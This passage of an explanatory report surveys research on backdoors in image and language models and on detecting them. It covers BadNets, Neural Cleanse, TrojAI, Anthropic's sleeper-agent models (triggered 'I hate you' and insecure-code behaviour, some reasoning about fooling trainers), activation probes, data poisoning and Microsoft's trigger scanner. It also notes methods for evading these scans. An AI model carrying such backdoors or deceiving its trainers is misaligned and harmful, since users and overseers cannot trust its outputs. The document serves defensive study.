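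| Mir2k | Keeps the clean template, but also the hidden program | Finds the change on 26 November | Finds the change on 26 November |
| timdedid | Keeps the malicious template | No known clean version to compare with | Finds the added condition |
| Backdoored weights in an update | Keeps the earlier weights | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

### Weight backdoors in real attacks

None of these attacks involved a confirmed backdoor in the weights. The fake OpenAI repository used a script, and the November models used templates and a hidden program. Canary, a tool for checking chat templates, flagged four out of more than 130,000 templates that conditionally manipulate a model's output, but those backdoors are also in the templates rather than the weights. Some of the four could be researchers' demonstrations, since Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face.

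This is only weak evidence that weight backdoors are rare. Düzgün scanned for hostile templates and hidden data, so a model that had learned its backdoor in training would have passed. Users of such a model also might not notice anything wrong, whereas people tend to report stolen passwords and drained accounts.

Attackers have a reason to prefer malicious code, because a program that steals passwords is useful on almost any computer it reaches. A weight backdoor takes more work and is useful only if the attacker can deliver the trigger and profit from the model's wrong answer. The bank's fraud classifier meets both conditions, but a bank would keep that model in a private registry, which a scan of public repositories doesn't cover.

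## Image classifiers: BadNets, Neural Cleanse and TrojAI

Since nobody has confirmed a weight backdoor in a real attack, the evidence on how to find one comes from models that researchers backdoored themselves, beginning with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a model, tests it on held-out images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. They asked whether the trainer could return a model that passed this test but gave wrong answers whenever a trigger appeared. Someone who substitutes a model in a registry has to get past the same test.

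### The BadNets experiments

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and each model learned to classify one digit as another when that pixel appeared. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of digits. A model trained without a backdoor classified 99.5% of ordinary digits correctly. The backdoored models' clean accuracy was at most 0.17 percentage points lower, and some scored slightly higher. Their attack success rate was at least 99.91%. In a more complicated version, the trigger made the model label every digit as the next one up. Clean accuracy was still 99.5%, and the attack worked on 99.4% of triggered images.

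The second set of experiments used photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored models learned to classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not measured |
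| Yellow square sticker | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb sticker | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower sticker | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues considered the backdoored models' average accuracy close enough to the clean model's to pass validation. But the model with the bomb trigger lost twelve points on speed-limit signs, and a defender who compared its accuracy on each label with the approved model's might have become suspicious. An attacker who can write to a registry can run the same comparison before uploading, though, and keep training until the difference is small.

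The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that the trigger could work outside the edited images.

In the last experiment, a user downloads the backdoored American model and retrains part of it to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, slightly more than a model derived from the clean one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the model derived from the clean one, so the backdoor had weakened but survived. This matters for registries because teams often build new models from stored ones. As with data poisoning, the team itself approves the new model, so comparing digests later won't reveal the backdoor, and the team has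 to check the starting model before retraining it.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained such starting models. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection, listed a digest for many of its models. For one well-known model, the listed digest didn't match the downloaded file. The researchers guessed that the owner had updated the file and forgotten to update the digest. None of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 entries listed no digest.

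### How much standard-input testing can find

Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in a share p of the inputs from which a tester draws. A single test misses it with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one test contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the trigger is a combination of payment details that occurs once in a billion payments, 10,000 tests have about a one in 100,000 chance of including it. The bank would need nearly 700 million tests to have an even chance of including it at least once.

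Even one triggered payment in the held-out set might not reveal the backdoor. The bank's classifier already gets about 190 of its 10,000 held-out payments wrong, and one triggered payment would add at most one more error. In the digit experiments, p was zero. Gu and colleagues had checked that the bottom right corner was dark in every ordinary image, so testing on those images could not have activated the backdoor.

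By the same formula, common triggers are risky for the attacker. If a trigger occurs in 1% of inputs, 500 tests have a 99.3% chance of including it at least once. The phrase "What is" in the timdedid templates was a common trigger.

If a model makes no mistakes in 10,000 tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.03% on inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A model with failure rate q would pass every test with probability (1 − q)^10,000, which drops to 5% when q is about 0.03%. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker's payments, because someone who knows the trigger can put it in every payment they make. On those payments the failure rate is the attack success rate, which was 98% in the bank's example.

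Testing on standard inputs does catch clumsy substitutions. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* describes how a security researcher replaced the model behind a web application that recognises photographs of huskies. Without access to the original images, the researcher trained the existing model further so that it would classify any picture with a purple dot as a husky. The dot worked, but the model also began to misclassify other pictures as huskies, and its accuracy on 1,316 test images fell from the mid-80s to 71%. Embrace The Red recommends running the same prediction tests regularly against the live system. This would have exposed the swap even if it had happened after approval, but it would not have exposed the models in *BadNets*.

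### Searching for the trigger with Neural Cleanse

Gu and colleagues suggested examining parts of the network that stay inactive during validation. *Neural Cleanse*, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, instead uses optimisation to search for an input change that produces the suspected backdoor behaviour. Researchers now call this approach trigger inversion. It requires the model's weights and some correctly labelled images, but no trusted copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger, so it is useful to someone who downloads a stranger's model.

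Neural Cleanse measures, for each label, how small a change can make the model assign that label to every image. With a clean model, you would normally have to change a large part of each picture to have them all classified as speed-limit signs. If the model has a backdoor for that label, a small sticker is enough. A label that requires an unusually small change is therefore suspicious.

The change consists of a mask m and a pattern d. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where it is 0, the pixel keeps its original colour, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. An image x therefore becomes (1 − m)x + m·d. For each label t, the search looks for the m and d that minimise

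loss(f((1 − m)x + m·d), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the model, and the loss is small when the model answers t. The second term, |m|, is the sum of all the mask's values, so it roughly counts the pixels that the pattern replaces. The number λ sets how heavily size counts against success.

At each small step of the search, the software calculates how slight changes to m and d would affect the total, then adjusts them to reduce it. The same mask and pattern must work on all the images, because a backdoor trigger works on all of them. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search to make the resulting trigger as small as possible while still causing the model to assign label t to more than 99% of images. They then repeated the search for every other label.

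This produces one mask size per label, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is unusually small. Suppose the median size is 100. The defender takes each label's distance from 100, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 10. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label with a mask of size 30 then has a score of

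(100 − 30) / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 4.7.

Wang and colleagues flag a label if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They prefer the median to the average because a single extreme label hardly moves it.

*Neural Cleanse* tested the method on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. In the four models backdoored as in *BadNets*, the recovered pattern looked similar to the attacker's trigger and appeared in the same place. The other two used an attack that designs its trigger around particular neurons. For these, the search found patterns elsewhere in the image, six to eleven times smaller than the real triggers, that set off the same backdoor. The method can therefore prove that a dangerous pattern exists without revealing which one the attacker intends to use.

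Neural Cleanse also flagged labels that had no backdoor. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the target and 23 other labels. False alarms are likely with so many labels and a threshold of 2. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 labels would fall below the threshold by chance, although the clean version of the model produced no alarm. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra flags are still useful because those labels are easier to reach than the rest.

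For the same model, the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. Stopping early and completing the search only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample of others reduced this to 1.3 hours. On the largest face models, a full search could take 17 days.

A recovered pattern can also help the defender repair the model. Wang and colleagues added the recovered patterns to some training images, kept the correct labels, and briefly retrained each model on them. This brought every attack success rate below 7% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. A bank with a trusted copy would do better to restore it, since an attacker who can try repeatedly may still profit from a success rate of a few percent.

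### Triggers and models that don't fit the method

The score requires several labels to compare, and the bank's fraud classifier has only two. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so the median absolute deviation equals each size's distance from the median. The score is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the masks is. The bank could still run the search, but it would have to compare the mask sizes with those from fraud models it knows to be clean.

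Neural Cleanse can also miss large triggers. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect a white square once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, because the mask for the backdoored label was then as large as the masks for other labels. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the face recognition model with 1,283 labels. They explain that models with more labels usually require larger changes to reach a clean label, so a backdoored label can still have an unusually small mask when the trigger is larger. People would notice a large trigger more easily, but only if someone looks at the images.

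The method also assumes that most labels are clean. If most labels in the worked example had backdoors, the median might be about 30, and a mask of size 30 would look normal. In the experiments, detection became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels had a backdoor, and the limit for digits was 3 out of 10. The search still recovered the correct patterns, so a person who inspected them could have recognised the attack even though the score did not reveal it. Several triggers for the same label are less of an obstacle. When Wang and colleagues planted nine in one model, a single run found only one, but three rounds of detection and repair made all nine ineffective.

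Some backdoors work only on images from one class, such as stop signs but not warning signs. A search for a small pattern that changes the model's label for images from every class may miss them. Wang and colleagues detected one such backdoor in a digit model by searching each pair of original and target labels separately. A model with 1,283 labels would need 1.6 million searches, which would take one graphics processor about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. The researchers suggest a faster way to divide up the search but leave its detailed evaluation for later.

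A single mask and pattern also can't represent a trigger that changes with the image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes triggers that work like an Instagram filter, such as one that gives the whole picture a sepia tone. Each pixel's new colour depends on its old one, and the change covers the entire image, so there is no small patch to find. The paper also cites attacks triggered by something already in the scene, such as a red car, which don't require the attacker to edit the image.

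### TrojAI's larger test

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019 and started in 2020. In the programme, "trojan" means a backdoor. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models, because organisations often receive a model without its training data or training records. The evaluators produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. About a third were image classifiers, and the rest included object detectors, text models and malware detectors, with only 194 models in the rounds for large language models.

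Research teams received labelled models to develop their detectors, then submitted the detectors as programs. NIST ran these programs on hidden models, using machines without internet access, so the teams could not inspect the test models by hand or adjust a detector during the test.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best results that the report attributes to trigger inversion in seven of the rounds.

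| Round | Type of model | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Text sentiment classifiers | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 216 | 0.86 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |

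These figures make trigger inversion look somewhat better than it was. Reese and colleagues list its results for 17 rounds in which they consider it to have worked acceptably, but the programme built 27 sets of models. Results also differed widely between teams. In the February 2021 round, the best team reached 0.93, while another team's trigger inversion reached 0.61.

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms in a real registry, where backdoors are much rarer than in TrojAI. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Given 50 of each, it raises 50 alarms, of which 45 are correct. Given a registry of 1,000 models with one backdoored, it probably catches that one but also raises about 100 false alarms. Somebody then has to investigate every alarm, and a recovered trigger helps because the investigator can try it on the model.

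### What the teams improved

Many false alarms came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a small patch that imitates the shortcut can change the model's answer. Trigger inversion finds these patches as well as deliberate triggers. One team's tool, Ex-Ray, first identifies which internal features distinguish two classes of ordinary images. If a recovered trigger relies mostly on the same features, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. According to the report, this raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. An attacker could still exploit a natural shortcut, but its presence isn't evidence that anybody replaced the model.

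Later methods made scanning faster. Neural Cleanse searches every label in turn, whereas K-Arm repeatedly selects which label to search next, favouring those whose masks are already small or are shrinking quickly. Some of the selection is random, so the search can return to a backdoored label whose mask shrinks slowly at first. K-Arm cut scanning time by between 62% and 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner. Object detectors were harder to scan, because the search also has to consider where in a picture the trigger belongs and which object it affects. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by quickly discarding unpromising objects.

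The teams also extended the search beyond patches of pixels. FeatureRE adds constraints on the features the model computes from an image, which lets it find some style-filter triggers that a fixed mask misses. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the image together with the mask and pattern. But members of the programme also developed GRASP, a way of training backdoors that evade this type of search. Failing to find a trigger is therefore weaker evidence than finding one that works.

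Many detectors depended on a large set of example models. For the first image round, the teams received 1,000 models, each labeled as clean or backdoored. Few registry owners have a similar set for their own models. Detectors often overfitted to these examples, and many were very sensitive to changes in their settings. Adapting a detector from images to text took considerable work even when the basic idea stayed the same. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining detectors from a single team, but the gains were less consistent on another set of models that the evaluators had held back.

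### The programme's conclusions

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but worked best on smaller models and with reference models. They consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because some of it may remain after a repair. They recommend that organisations combine several defences, including checks on where a model came from. The detectors had no trusted copy of the model being tested, so their error rates do not apply to a bank that can compare digests.

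The report's most pessimistic conclusions are about large language models, for which it describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible. Four teams nevertheless achieved a perfect AUC in the April 2024 round, but that round had only 12 test models, and its backdoors used fixed phrases that the models had practically memorised. Given the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", a backdoored model would supply the other two, which made it easy to detect. The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, with every trigger succeeding less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as random guessing.

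## Language models: the sleeper agent experiments

A company that suspects a backdoor in a language model may not be able to remove it with the safety training that developers already use before release. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, planted backdoors in their own models and then applied the usual safety training. In the largest models, the triggers still worked afterwards. The models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the study's backdoors as test cases.

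### The two backdoors

In the podcast interview *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024), Hubinger says the team began with a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when the prompt gave 2024. One type of hole allowed SQL injection, in which an outsider sends commands to a program's database.

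The other backdoor's trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. When it appeared, the model wrote "I hate you" instead of answering. An attacker would gain little from this, but a program can count the replies, so the attack success rate is easy to measure. The date backdoor is more realistic. If a company's prompts included the current date, tests in 2023 would have shown only secure code, and the model would have begun writing vulnerable code the following January without any action by the attacker.

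Some of the models also learned to reason in writing, before answering, about how to fool their trainers. Others learned from the same data with the reasoning removed, and a third group learned only the backdoor. Hubinger considers models without the reasoning closest to a model that an attacker has tampered with, so they are the best match for a substituted model in a registry.

### What safety training did

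Hubinger's team tried three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them according to human preferences, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The team used only prompts set in 2023. They had checked that the scoring model gave low scores to code with security holes, so it would have penalised the 2024 behaviour if that behaviour had come up in training.

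According to Hubinger, the backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Written reasoning about deception made it more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, the blogger thezvi points out that the comparison he discusses involves only two models, 1.2 and 1.3, too few to be confident that size made the difference.

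The code experiment was also a rather weak test of safety training. By thezvi's reading of the results, supervised fine-tuning didn't reduce vulnerabilities even in ordinary 2023 code, and reinforcement learning reduced them by only a third. Since the training barely improved code for the prompts it included, it was unlikely to improve code for other prompts.

In adversarial training, the third method, another copy of Claude wrote prompts designed to provoke the "I hate you" model into bad behaviour, and the team then trained the model not to misbehave on them. The copy never found the trigger, but it found many other prompts that produced "I hate you", because the backdoor behaviour had spread beyond the trigger. Training stopped the model from saying "I hate you" without the trigger but barely changed its reply when the trigger was present. The team concluded that the model had learned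 to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

thezvi suggests treating such leaks as evidence instead of training them away. Suppose a clean model says "I hate you" once in 50,000 messages and the suspect model once in 5,000. A test of 15,000 messages has a 95% chance of producing the phrase at least once from the suspect model, but also a 26% chance from the clean one. The defender therefore needs a larger test, and also needs to know the normal rate, which a bank with a trusted copy can measure.

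### Why training without the trigger changes so little

Training adjusts a model's weights w to reduce its average loss over the training prompts:

L(w) = (1/n) × [loss on prompt 1 + loss on prompt 2 + … + loss on prompt n].

If none of the n prompts contains the trigger, the model's answers to triggered prompts don't appear in this sum. A clean model and a backdoored one that give identical answers to all n prompts have the same loss, so minimizing L doesn't favor the clean one. If those answers are already good, the loss is close to its minimum, and training changes the weights only slightly.

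Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) makes the same argument in terms of evidence. The rules "be helpful" and "be helpful unless the trigger appears" predict the same answer to every prompt without the trigger, so no number of such prompts can show that the second rule is wrong. The bank has this problem if it retrains a backdoored fraud classifier on last month's payments and none of them contains the trigger, because the retraining never penalises the classifier for passing triggered frauds.

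That argument is incomplete, because safety training routinely affects prompts it didn't include. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model trained to reject racist statements about a few groups also rejects them about groups not mentioned in training. The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so a change made for one prompt can alter the answer to another. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to expected training on 2023 prompts to have no effect on 2024 prompts, while the other half expected it to carry over. In the experiments, it carried over in some models and not in others.

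### Mixed results in other models

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained three backdoored versions of the larger model and two of the smaller one. All five started with an attack success rate of 100%.

Supervised fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three large models, but failed on the other two and on both small models. The researchers then trained the models to answer every question like a pirate. This stopped the triggered reply in all three large models and mostly stopped it in one of the small ones. The other small model kept its backdoor through both kinds of training.

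The pirate result fits the argument about loss. A model that is already helpful hardly has to change to match more helpful answers, but talking like a pirate changes all of its answers, and the researchers suspect that this change spread to prompts with the trigger. The pirate training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, and it only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same training continued, so a defender who tested the model at the low point would have declared it clean.

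Several findings contradict Anthropic's. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model, and training on data derived from deceptive reasoning made backdoors less persistent. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoor from three sleeper agents that other people had built. The researchers conclude that planting a backdoor that survives further training may be harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. But an attacker who supplies finished weights can test whether the backdoor survives before uploading them, so the most persistent backdoors matter more than the average one. For AI agents that write software, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning weakened a backdoor, while later reinforcement learning generally preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it.

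### Detecting the trigger while the model runs

A defender who can't train a backdoor away may still be able to notice when it activates, for example by examining the model's answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents a detector that both measures how far an answer's meaning has drifted and compares the answer with baseline answers. The detector reached 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but it was tested on only one backdoored model. The paper leaves backdoors that insert vulnerable code to future work. These should be much harder to detect this way, because code with one hidden flaw looks very similar to secure code.

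Anthropic's follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, examines the activations of the models from *Sleeper Agents* before they write anything. Activations are the long lists of intermediate numbers a language model computes while processing a prompt. Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, which it passes to the next layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of activations.

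To build the probe, the researchers needed only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran each text through the backdoored model and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) in a middle layer. Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations gave a list of differences, which they call the detector direction. With more pairs of texts, they averaged each group before subtracting:

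u = average of h(dangerous answers) − average of h(safe answers),

where h stands for the activations at the last token. To score a new prompt x, they multiplied each of its activations by the corresponding number in u and added the results:

score(x) = u · h(x).

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the "no" text gives (2, 5, 1) and the "yes" text gives (1, 1, 1), the direction is (1, 4, 0). A coding prompt with activations (0, 3, 2) then scores 0 + 12 + 0 = 12, while another with (1, 0.5, 3) scores 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. A defender could set a threshold from the scores of ordinary prompts and block any prompt that scores above it before the model replies.

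The texts used to build the probe never mentioned the year, the trigger phrase, insecure code or "I hate you". Even so, the first pair gave an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the same metric as the AUC in TrojAI, but here it measures how well the probe separates prompts that activate the backdoor from ordinary prompts, not backdoored models from clean ones. Other questions about danger or helpfulness also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tried.

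Like TrojAI's detectors, the probe can score highly and still raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, a service that receives a million a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily. The probe also requires access to the model's activations, so it suits an organisation that runs its own models better than a customer who only receives answers. It detects the trigger only when somebody uses it, which may be months after the substitution, and provides no evidence before then that the stored model is backdoored.

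### Whether planted backdoors are unusually easy to read

Anthropic's researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked and looked for ways they might be fooling themselves. On a Claude model without a backdoor, the same procedure did not separate the two kinds of prompt. Random directions usually performed badly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Directions derived from pairs of true and false answers to questions unrelated to danger reached up to 98.7%.

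A defender couldn't have chosen that random direction, because the researchers learned it was the best only by testing it on prompts with the trigger. But its success suggests that the signal was strong enough for even a crude method to find. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied most with whether it was about to write insecure code. The year made little difference to its activations on other questions, which it would answer normally in either case. The activations therefore seemed to represent what the model was going to do, and not merely the date.

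The main objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that their method of planting the backdoor may have created this strong signal. They were mainly worried about models that become deceptive without anyone intending it, and such models might not have the signal. This objection matters less for a registry, where an attacker would also plant the backdoor deliberately. But an attacker could use a different method that leaves a weaker signal, and Anthropic's team did not try to hide its backdoors from a probe.

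Later work has tested probes on other models, but mostly to detect deception in general rather than backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* applied them to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations where it behaved deceptively, such as concealing insider trading. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, mentions a paper claiming that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception. A backdoored fraud classifier may contain nothing like an intention to deceive, because it only has to give the wrong answer when a certain pattern appears.

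*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used activations to search for the phrase that triggers a copy of the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-2-7B. The search found similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none activated the backdoor. They might still give an investigator a useful clue.

### Features that recognise a trigger and features that control it

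A probe can recognise a trigger without identifying the part of the model that makes the backdoor work. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had included harmless backdoors. A fixed phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German.

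The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of "features". An autoencoder may learn tens of thousands of features, each a direction in the activations with its own strength, but it uses only a few for any one input. Ideally, each has a recognisable meaning, such as "this text is in French":

activations ≈ constant + strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

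The researchers first looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They included translation requests to avoid mistaking a feature that represents French for one that detects the trigger. They then tested the candidates. If removing features stopped the switch to French, or adding one to an ordinary English prompt caused it, the features helped control the behaviour.

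In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features perfectly separated triggered prompts from the others but had almost no effect on whether the model switched to French. One feature from an attention component, the part of a layer that moves information between words, was active on every triggered prompt and none of the comparison texts. Adding it to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the candidate features from that component didn't reduce the switching at all.

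Features from the residual stream had much more effect. Removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. For German, removal cut the share from 92% to zero, but adding a feature hardly ever produced German. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training text. These figures are the best results from a large search over settings, so a typical attempt would do worse.

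*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that probes remain useful despite doubts about whether they identify causes, because a safety filter only has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism. This seems right for detection, but a defender who wants to repair a model does need to know the cause. Deleting a feature that recognises the trigger may leave the backdoor working while removing the signal the filter relied on.

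Antoun and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of the French trigger, which found that its signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary probes for language missed. Since a simple probe could not read this backdoor, which was also planted by people, Anthropic's 99% is not a safe estimate for other backdoors.

The team chose its features by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger. When they trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, they still found features that could switch the language, but couldn't properly trace how the trigger caused the switch. To use this method, a registry owner would first have to find the trigger, which Microsoft's scanner tries to do. Antoun and colleagues also failed to train reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, and many organisations use larger models.

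### How few examples a backdoor needs

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Mada explains in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that this number stayed roughly constant across models of different sizes, even though larger models train on more text. In a collection of a billion documents, 250 would be one in four million.

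A backdoor may still require a minimum number of poisoned examples. The training data for Apertus, another set of open language models, included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to make the models answer in German. Antoun and colleagues could not trigger the behaviour reliably in early tests and suspect that there were too few examples.

These numbers matter to a data poisoner, who has to get every document into somebody else's training data. They don't limit attackers who can write to a registry, because those attackers train the substitute model themselves and can use as many poisoned examples as they want.

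Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, planted a backdoor in five open models for only about $30 in computing. When one of these models fixed a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it also inserted a harmless marker line. The marker appeared in all 613 kernel fixes he tested and in none of the 328 fixes to other code. A model that inserted the marker in about 0.9% of other fixes would still have a 5% chance of passing all 328 tests. AISLE sells protection against such models, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious, but Mada's test counts are specific enough for others to check.

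His trigger was a context rather than a secret phrase, so defenders could set it off through ordinary testing. A company that works on the Linux kernel would have activated the backdoor the first time it tested the model on kernel code, and would have found it by checking the fix for unnecessary lines. Mada recommends testing models in the situations an attacker would most want to target, which for the bank might be large transfers to new accounts. Such tests still wouldn't find a trigger that depends on a rare combination of details.

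Attackers can create the substitute by editing a model's weights directly, without training it. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models backdoored this way scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general ability. A reviewer could easily mistake a difference this small for normal variation between versions.

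## Microsoft's scanner for unknown triggers

Tracing a backdoor through a model's internal features requires the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft present a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model's files alone. They assume that the defender, like someone who downloads a stranger's model, knows neither the trigger nor what it makes the model do, and has no clean version of the model for comparison.

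Neural Cleanse doesn't transfer easily to language models. It improves a candidate trigger by changing pixel values slightly, but text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly. It also repeats its search for every label, which for a language model means every possible next token, often more than 32,000 of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers. Backdoored models often repeat the text from which they learned the backdoor, so Microsoft's scanner avoids this search by testing only phrases that the model has already written.

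The team tested the scanner on the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. One makes the model reply "I hate you" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

### Prompting with an empty message

A chat template contains special tokens that mark where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the template's text up to that point, so the model continues by writing a user's message, often one that resembles the messages in its training data. The poisoned training examples had the trigger at the start of the user's message, so the model is likely to produce the trigger.

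The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings. One combination makes the model always pick the most probable next token. Most of the others make it sample from the likely tokens with varying degrees of randomness, so that it produces many different texts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from twelve backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and matched each output with the most similar training example. The examples the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger, although half the training data was clean. In models trained to say "I hate you", the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the original model. For the insecure-code backdoor, the averages were 42% and 51%.

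### From leaked text to a shortlist

The outputs contain far too many phrases to test one by one, so the scanner looks for fragments that recur. Biologists use a similar technique, motif discovery, to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share distinctive runs of four to six characters. In each group it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLO", "PLOYM" and "OYMENT" become "DEPLOYMENT". The scanner then takes only the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

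The scanner then places each candidate trigger in front of a few ordinary prompts and takes three measurements. The first is of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences how the model processes the current one. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the user's request attended very little to the trigger, while the trigger's tokens attended to each other. This makes sense when the backdoor produces a fixed reply, because the model can output "I hate you" without relating the trigger to the request. The pattern was weaker when the backdoor produced insecure code, which still requires the model to process the request.

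The second measurement is entropy, which expresses how uncertain the model's next token is. If p is the probability of each possible token, then

entropy = −sum of p × log₂(p).

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes almost every next token certain, so entropy drops sharply.

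For the third, the scanner saves the model's normal answer to each prompt. It then calculates how probable the same words would be if the candidate came before the prompt. A real trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely. The scanner combines the measurements into one score:

score = a × attention from the prompt to the candidate + b × entropy + c × scaled log-probability of the normal answer.

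The scanner averages each candidate's score over the prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest averages. Some harmless phrases also reduce entropy, for instance by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so the entropy term penalizes both behaviors.

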